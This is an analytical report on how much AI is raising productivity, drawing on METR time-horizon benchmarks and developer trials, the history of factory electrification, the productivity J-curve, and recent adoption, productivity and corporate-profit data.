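Even well-measured time horizons can give a misleading picture of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who treats every doubling as an equal step will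 misjudge how fast AI improved at different times.

### From test tasks to real jobs

In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin goes further, arguing that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks involve no negotiation or teamwork, few require the worker to economise on scarce resources, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people from its own circles.

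METR agrees with much of the criticism of its tasks. It says that its human times fit a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knows a project would work faster, and that AI does worse on messier tasks. But Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. The horizon appears to measure something real about software work, even if it is a poor guide to how long an AI could do somebody's job.

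The November update also tested models' judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version of the same test. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors might grade an approach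 unlike their own too harshly. Still, the split between engineering and research was clear, and it would be easy to miss on a benchmark that tests only engineering.

OpenAI sees similar unevenness in its own work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. That is quick progress, but agents that could complete week-long tasks half the time would be expected to do far better on tasks this short. Success also varied by the kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

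Naam uses these data to estimate that the 80% horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies a horizon 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI. But part of this gap comes from METR's human times, because an expert may finish one of its tasks up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, the remaining gap is about threefold, close to Redwood Research's estimate that horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

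*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 paid projects that human freelancers had already completed, including video, 3D models and architectural drawings. Evaluators compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. The test is stricter than most benchmarks because a nearly finished video gets no credit, and its projects are much more varied than METR's. However, the score dates from October 2025. At the rate METR reports, time horizons have doubled more than three times since then, so the 2.5% should not be treated as a limit on what agents can do now.

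### The 2025 trial with programmers

An AI that cannot do a job alone may still help a capable person do it. The best way to find out is to choose at random which tasks people may use AI for. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR did this with 16 programmers, using the AI tools of February to June 2025. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, which publish their code and accept outside contributions. On average, they had five years' experience on their own project, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

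Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

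| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| The programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, when on average it had raised it to 71. They judged tasks reasonably well in general, and their forecasts of how long each one would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after months of using it.

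The screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking what it wrote. With AI allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. It lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years.

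Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This suggests that inexperience with the tools does not explain the slowdown, but with 16 people, such comparisons are weak evidence. The main result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save a lot of time.

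The choice of measurement also mattered. Earlier field studies had reported gains of 14 to 51% by counting output such as lines of code. In METR's trial, the programmers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. That would have counted as a large productivity gain by lines of code, even though the tasks took longer.

### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers had adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a whole task with little supervision. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), so both results are compatible with no effect. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity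 in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of about 6% for the whole sample and from 5% to 25% for different kinds of tasks and programmers.

METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because of who took part. More programmers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably put others off. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so the experiment did not measure these 90% time savings.

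Programmers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR therefore thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, and that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before. It says the experiment is only very weak evidence of how much more. The 2025 slowdown no longer describes current tools, but nobody has measured their effect equally well. Some programmers report enormous speedups, but the first trial gives good reason to doubt such reports.

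### Novices in a laboratory

AI help with physical work is harder to test on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. The groups were about equally inexperienced at the start, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

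Hong and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in how many people completed the series. Computer-based tests had suggested a large benefit, since access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Knowing the right answer evidently did not make up for a lack of practical skill. But so few people in either group finished the series that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025.

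### From one task to a whole firm

Without random assignment, keen users pick the tasks that suit AI, and a researcher cannot tell how much of the difference in results comes from the tool. Random assignment fixes this, but only for the people and tasks that stay in the experiment. METR has considered assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, as Hong and colleagues did. Programmers could then no longer hold back individual tasks depending on how they were assigned. But even more programmers might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise for the same number of people. Benchmarks and case studies avoid these recruitment problems because they test the AI alone, but for the same reason they cannot show whether people work better with it.

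Randomized trials are also slow compared with AI progress. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their experiment ended. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold in six months and eightfold in a year, so the exact speedup or slowdown a trial measures is likely to be out of date soon after publication. The programmers' mistake about their own speed may last longer, since better models do not automatically make people better at judging how much time they save.

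Even an up-to-date trial would not measure a firm's overall gain. If programmers spend only a third of their week coding, as the bank's programmers did in the earlier example, the 18% cut in coding time that METR measured for its returning programmers would save them 6% of their working time.

Controlled tests can also understate the gains from AI. METR's participants sometimes worked on something else while an agent was busy, and some chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI. A firm might profit from projects it would never have started without AI, and an experiment that times a fixed list of tasks would not measure that gain.

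## How long earlier technologies took to pay off

Timed trials do not measure the gains a firm makes by changing what work it does and how. Economic historians think these gains account for most of the value of a general-purpose technology, which is one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, such as steam power or electricity. The usual example is the electric motor. American factories probably first used one to run machines in 1883, but their productivity did not rise quickly until the 1920s.

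### Electric motors in factories

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine. The engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

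The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Owners gained little from this change because the factory worked as it had before and energy usually made up only 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. Even a 25% saving on fuel would have cut total costs by less than 1%.

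Some factories then tried "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Others used "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive and saved little money on power. But once the shafts were gone, owners could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the building. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been, and a factory could expand without rehanging its shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers were early enthusiasts, and no comparable gains appeared in national statistics for almost twenty years.

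Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Devine thinks unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. One shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

Productivity followed the rebuilding of factories more closely than the arrival of motors. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) measures it as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In American manufacturing, TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over a decade, growth of 1% a year lets a factory make about 10% more from the same inputs, while 5% a year lets it make 63%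 more. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. Most had steam plants that still worked, and scrapping them early would have lost money. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* notes that plenty of entrepreneurs compared steam with electricity and still chose steam until about 1910. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only around 1914 to 1917. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

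Electrification was only one cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright argue that these labor changes and electrification reinforced each other, so electricity's forty-year delay need not apply to other new technologies.

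### Solow's remark about computers

The economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*. Businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity growth had slowed.

The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric dynamos. His explanation was that firms had bought computers but had not yet reorganised around them. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviews rival explanations, including that computers were too small a part of the economy's capital to make much difference.

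Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, which seemed to support David, but it slowed again around 2004. Output per hour in Australia grew by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2021, according to Syverson's slides *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022). It would double in 32 years at the first rate and in 58 at the second. Growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The computer surge lasted only about a decade, even though computers kept improving, so a long wait does not guarantee gains as large as electricity's.

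### The productivity J-curve

Some of the early disappointment may be a measurement error. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) examines the redesign and training that a general-purpose technology requires. These are investments, much as a new building is, but national accounts measure them poorly. While a firm is making them, statisticians count the cost but not the asset being created, so productivity looks worse than it is. Later, the uncounted asset helps produce goods that statisticians do count, so productivity looks better than it is.

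Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to design a new way of working, and their time is worth as much as before.

| Year | Goods made | Uncounted work on the new process | True output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | none | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | $90,000 |
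| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $11.5 million | none | $11.5 million | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, stays low for a year and then jumps by 28%, while true output stays level and then rises by 15%. Even the 15% overstates the firm's gain in efficiency, because part of the extra $1.5 million is an ordinary return on the $2 million it put into the new process. If that return, including enough to cover wear, is $500,000, the firm has become only 10% more efficient. The error in measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

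Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden assets. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they treat the other $2 million as a sign of assets that the accounts leave out. With this method, they estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They find that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

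The widening of that gap adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between 2004 and 2017. The same correction raises growth before 2004, so it can explain little of the slowdown afterwards. The method also assumes that investors value firms correctly. If they are too excited about AI, the method will count some of that excitement as an asset.

A failed technology also looks much like a J-curve at first, since in both cases firms spend money and statisticians see no gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the promise of recent technology may be unfounded, an explanation they credit to the economist Robert Gordon. Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend AI should therefore say roughly when they expect the upturn.

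A new technology may take even longer to raise wages than to show up in economic statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite "Engels' pause", a half-century of the British industrial revolution in which wages stagnated while industry advanced. American factory workers in the 1920s fared better because their wages had already risen.

### How quickly countries adopt technologies

Economists have also measured adoption more broadly, because two or three famous examples could mislead. Comin and Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies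 developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

The average of 45 years is a poor forecast for AI because it covers two centuries of inventions and many poor countries, and people in much of the world already use chatbots. But the average measures only how long a technology takes to reach a country, and the benefits can come much later. American factories had electric motors for more than thirty years before their productivity rose sharply.

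Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, report that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling behind in how much they use them. This is a reason to doubt Amodei's guess that half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, since a medicine could arrive quickly and still reach few patients.

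### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case that AI will follow the same pattern. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". They separate invention, innovation and diffusion, and divide diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives examples from programming. Language models are the invention, a code editor built on one is the innovation, and individuals who use AI to make simple apps are early adopters. Adaptation would bring "extreme personalization", presumably software made to suit each user.

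Each stage is limited by something different. Invention depends on research breakthroughs, and innovation depends on someone turning a capable model into a useful product. Early adoption depends on how fast people learn and change their habits. Adaptation is the hardest to speed up because it may require whole organisations to change or many parties to agree on new rules. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

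Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change in safety-critical work, where they say use lags decades behind what the technology can do. A programmer can run a piece of AI-written code and discard it if it fails, but an airline cannot undo a failed landing. Regulators therefore want evidence before the technology is used, which takes time to collect.

Many readers took the essay to mean that AI was overrated. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in September with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that they expect AI to have profound effects and do not predict that models will stop improving. Interest in the essay had surged that summer when GPT-5 disappointed people, which they found strange because they had never argued that models would improve slowly. They say that a breakthrough should not count against their argument either. They expected 2027 to look much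 like 2025 and declined to describe 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call their thesis "almost tautological". AI brings benefits when people put it to use, and that depends on much besides what the models can do. This weak version of the thesis is hard to deny, but it doesn't include a timeline. To conclude from it that change will be slow, one must also believe that smarter machines won't remove the obstacles outside the models much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this, although they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

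Their best argument for it is that AI often speeds up work that was not causing delays. Earlier software has already made many office tasks quick, and what remains slow is often slow because of regulation. In law and science, competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, neither is closer to winning and the judge has more to read.

### Why AI might spread faster

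To electrify, a factory owner had to buy motors and wire the building, whereas a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they don't show that the effect is slight. Old steam plants and expensive power delayed electrification in many factories, and a firm that rents AI by the month faces no close equivalent of either.

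AI could also help with its own adoption. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free, because factories needed expert help to benefit fully from them. OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. An AI able to do those engineers' work could help every customer at once, rewriting old software and training staff. It would have less influence over regulators or unions.

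New firms may not need to adapt. Amodei expects start-ups to take customers from slow competitors. Devine's history partly supports him, since owners building new factories could design them around unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. The change still took decades because the old factories stayed profitable. A software start-up can grow much faster than a factory, but a new bank or hospital still needs a licence and the public's trust.

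The best argument that AI will bring gains sooner than electricity did is that an AI able to replace a worker would require less reorganisation than a motor did. Replacing a steam engine with a motor gained almost nothing by itself because energy was a small part of a factory's costs, but wages are usually a much larger part. Suppose wages make up 60% of a firm's costs and AI takes over a third of the work at half the price. Costs fall by 10% before the firm reorganises. But this requires AI that can do whole jobs. If agents can do the engineering in a project but not the research, as in the test with two unpublished papers, the firm still has to reorganise so that people can do the rest.

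The blogger oliviahelens makes a more general objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. She is right that slow beginnings prove little, since electricity's effects were also gradual until the 1920s.

### Evidence that would favour each side

High test scores and large numbers of users fit both views. Weak productivity figures do too for now, because of the J-curve. A better test would be to compare firms that have reorganised around AI with firms that have merely bought it. If only the reorganised firms gain much, and only after several years, AI is behaving like the electric motor. If the other firms also cut their costs sharply, the comparison with motors is misleading.

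How new firms fare is another good test. Narayanan and Kapoor would look right if companies built around AI grew but established ones kept most of their customers, and if hospitals and airlines still relied on human judgement long after AI matched it in trials. Amodei would look right if start-ups built around AI took over large industries within a few years, or if regulators began to approve new uses in months.

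The breadth of the gains also matters. In the 1920s, about forty years after the first factory motor, productivity growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing. If AI sped up productivity growth across most of the economy by the early 2030s, about a decade after ChatGPT appeared, it would have spread several times as fast as electricity. Gains confined to programming and a few kinds of office work would fit the slower view better, even if they were large.

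## What adoption and productivity data show so far

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on U.S. productivity appears small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think this is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the newest models came out.

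The effects of building AI are easier to see than the effects of using it. Companies have bought so many chips for data centres that memory prices have risen. Carollo and colleagues think higher memory and software prices have raised headline inflation. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs look small and mixed. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, because AI has the usual features of a general-purpose technology.

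### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of AI adoption at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, depending on what the survey counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, December 2025 | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
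| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. If one firm with 910 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each don't, only 10% of the firms have adopted AI, but 91% of the workers have an employer that uses it. Some of those workers will never use it themselves, so the share of workers using AI may fall between those two figures.

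The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has the longest official series on AI adoption, but its question changed in November 2025. Until then, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which missed a firm that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements. The new question asks about AI use in "any of its business functions". Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, which the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes to the new wording. A chart that joins the two series without noting the change makes adoption seem to have almost doubled in a few weeks.

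Adoption has kept rising since the change. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 19.8% in early May. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The AI Divide In Businesses* cites an analysis of the same survey that put it at 21.7% in July, up from 17.7% in January. Up to May, the growth came from firms with at least 20 employees, while adoption among smaller firms did not change significantly. About 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% in retail.

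A few months of data can mislead. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* took a small fall in the old Census series as a sign that demand for AI was "surprisingly flimsy". Around the same time, the Real-Time Population Survey recorded its strongest quarterly growth yet in AI use at work.

The doubters have a stronger case when they point to how lightly people use AI. In Allen's figures, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Census survey, reports that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions covered. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into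 their core operations. The businesses had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so their adoption rate is probably unusually high.

### From code to finished software

Large gains should appear first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and the tools have improved fastest at their work. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review first). In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what most firms would see.

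The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46.

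Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, estimated gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The developers certainly produced more, but it is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused.

Developers can also reach such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces or working longer hours, but neither seems to explain much of the increase. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, also involved large, mature projects.

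The company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became more likely to approve code without commenting.

Spending also rose as developers used the tools more, with Claude Code going from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44 pull requests a month, the April figure works out to about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with an engineer's pay.

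He and colleagues could not tell how much the added code was worth. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer by tracking the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from the first line to the finished release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

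| Stage of production | Output relative to working without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, the figure most often quoted for coding activity, but releases rose by only 30%, and even a release may have no users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number had risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four.

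Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. A weak link is a task that production cannot do without, so its slowness limits total output however fast the other tasks become. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage supplies with human effort. If the two have equal weight, a simple version of the formula is:

Y = (½X^r + ½H^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the output of the stage, X is what the previous stage supplies and H is human effort, with all three starting at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If human effort stays the same, doubling X raises output by 21% and increasing X tenfold raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could add. The exact limit depends on the weights, which are equal here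 only for illustration. Firms could exceed that limit with AI that writes code needing less review or that takes over the later stages.

The study leaves out an important category, software that companies build for their own use. A program that helped one warehouse run better, for example, would not appear in any app store. Demirer and colleagues also cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or whether people need more time to find them.

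### The cost of checking

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects the slow human stages to keep limiting AI in most office work. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) points out that a spreadsheet may contain bad data but its arithmetic is reliable, whereas an AI system can make plausible errors. Whoever is responsible for the result therefore has to check it, which requires the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". If AI cuts the drafting of a contract from five hours to one, but a lawyer then spends three hours checking it, the firm saves one hour instead of four.

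Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed a motion containing citations that AI had invented. The firm's reviewers missed them, but opposing lawyers caught them. By contrast, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% in a large study of customer support, where tasks were standardised and answers were easier to judge.

The software company's experience supports part of Frey's argument, since its developers soon wrote more code than their colleagues could review. But the company then avoided much of the extra reviewing by having AI review AI-written code, and the share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, but it is a reason to doubt that people must always do the checking. Law and medicine may be different,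 because an AI reviewer cannot take legal responsibility for a mistake.

The need to check AI output also cannot explain why new apps find so few users, because their makers have already released them. Either the apps aren't worth having, or people have no time for more apps, a problem that better AI reviewers would not fix.

### National productivity

Estimates of American productivity growth in 2025 differ enough for both sides to cite them. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist behind the J-curve, estimated growth of about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and argued that firms were beginning to benefit from their earlier investments. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He also cited annualized economic growth of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. Mint's *The AI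 productivity boom is not here (yet)* puts that quarter's economic growth at 1.4% and productivity growth for the year at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average.

Frey prefers a measure from the San Francisco Fed that corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. By that measure, productivity grew by just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025.

Part of the growth in output also came from building data centres, which counts towards GDP whether or not anyone later uses them productively. Tighter immigration policy probably raised average productivity too, by removing workers from industries such as farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low.

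The timing also makes it harder to credit AI with the recent acceleration in productivity. The think tank EIG calculates that productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. But ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, when investment in AI was still small. The acceleration could have begun because more people were changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic eased. AI may have contributed since then.

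Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries that had adopted more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but AI adoption explained little of the national pickup. A small set of industries accounted for most of the pickup, while the factory gains of the 1920s were much broader.

Firms' reports are consistent with a small effect. The Japanese article *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (@IT, 2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the companies used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year, which would be impossible to detect in national figures.

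The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week. Even if each hour of use saved half an hour of work, someone with a 40-hour week would save less than 2% of their working time. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In *High hopes*, the investment writer Joachim Klement compares the survey to a Rorschach test. Optimists notice that adoption is rising quickly and the tools are improving, while sceptics notice that gains so far have been tiny, even though the easiest ones should have come first.

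### Profits outside the technology industry

On 24 October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI* summarises his evidence. He compared seven technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the giants but stayed flat at the rest.

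That is good evidence against a large and general boost to profits, but "zero" goes too far. Nobody knows what the 493 companies' margins would have been without AI. If AI cut costs by 1% at one company in ten, average costs would fall by 0.1%, which changes in wages or interest rates would easily hide. Competition can hide bigger gains. If every insurer used AI to handle claims more cheaply and cut its premiums, customers would benefit while the insurers' margins stayed the same. Slok also separates the giants from everyone else, not technology from other industries. The 493 include technology companies such as Oracle, and Nvidia, one of the giants, profits much more from selling AI chips than from using AI.

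McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, gives a less bleak picture. 37% of respondents said AI had affected their company's earnings before interest and tax. That share had not grown in a year, even though the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. The 37% includes companies reporting an effect of any size, and McKinsey earns money advising companies on AI.

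Slok's comparison doesn't cover small businesses. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44% described AI's financial impact as positive and 27% reported no impact so far. Frequent users were also more likely to report growing revenue, but that may be because growing businesses have more work to give to AI.

Managers may overestimate the gains from AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that measured gains lagged behind the gains the executives perceived. The programmers METR studied similarly overestimated their own speed.

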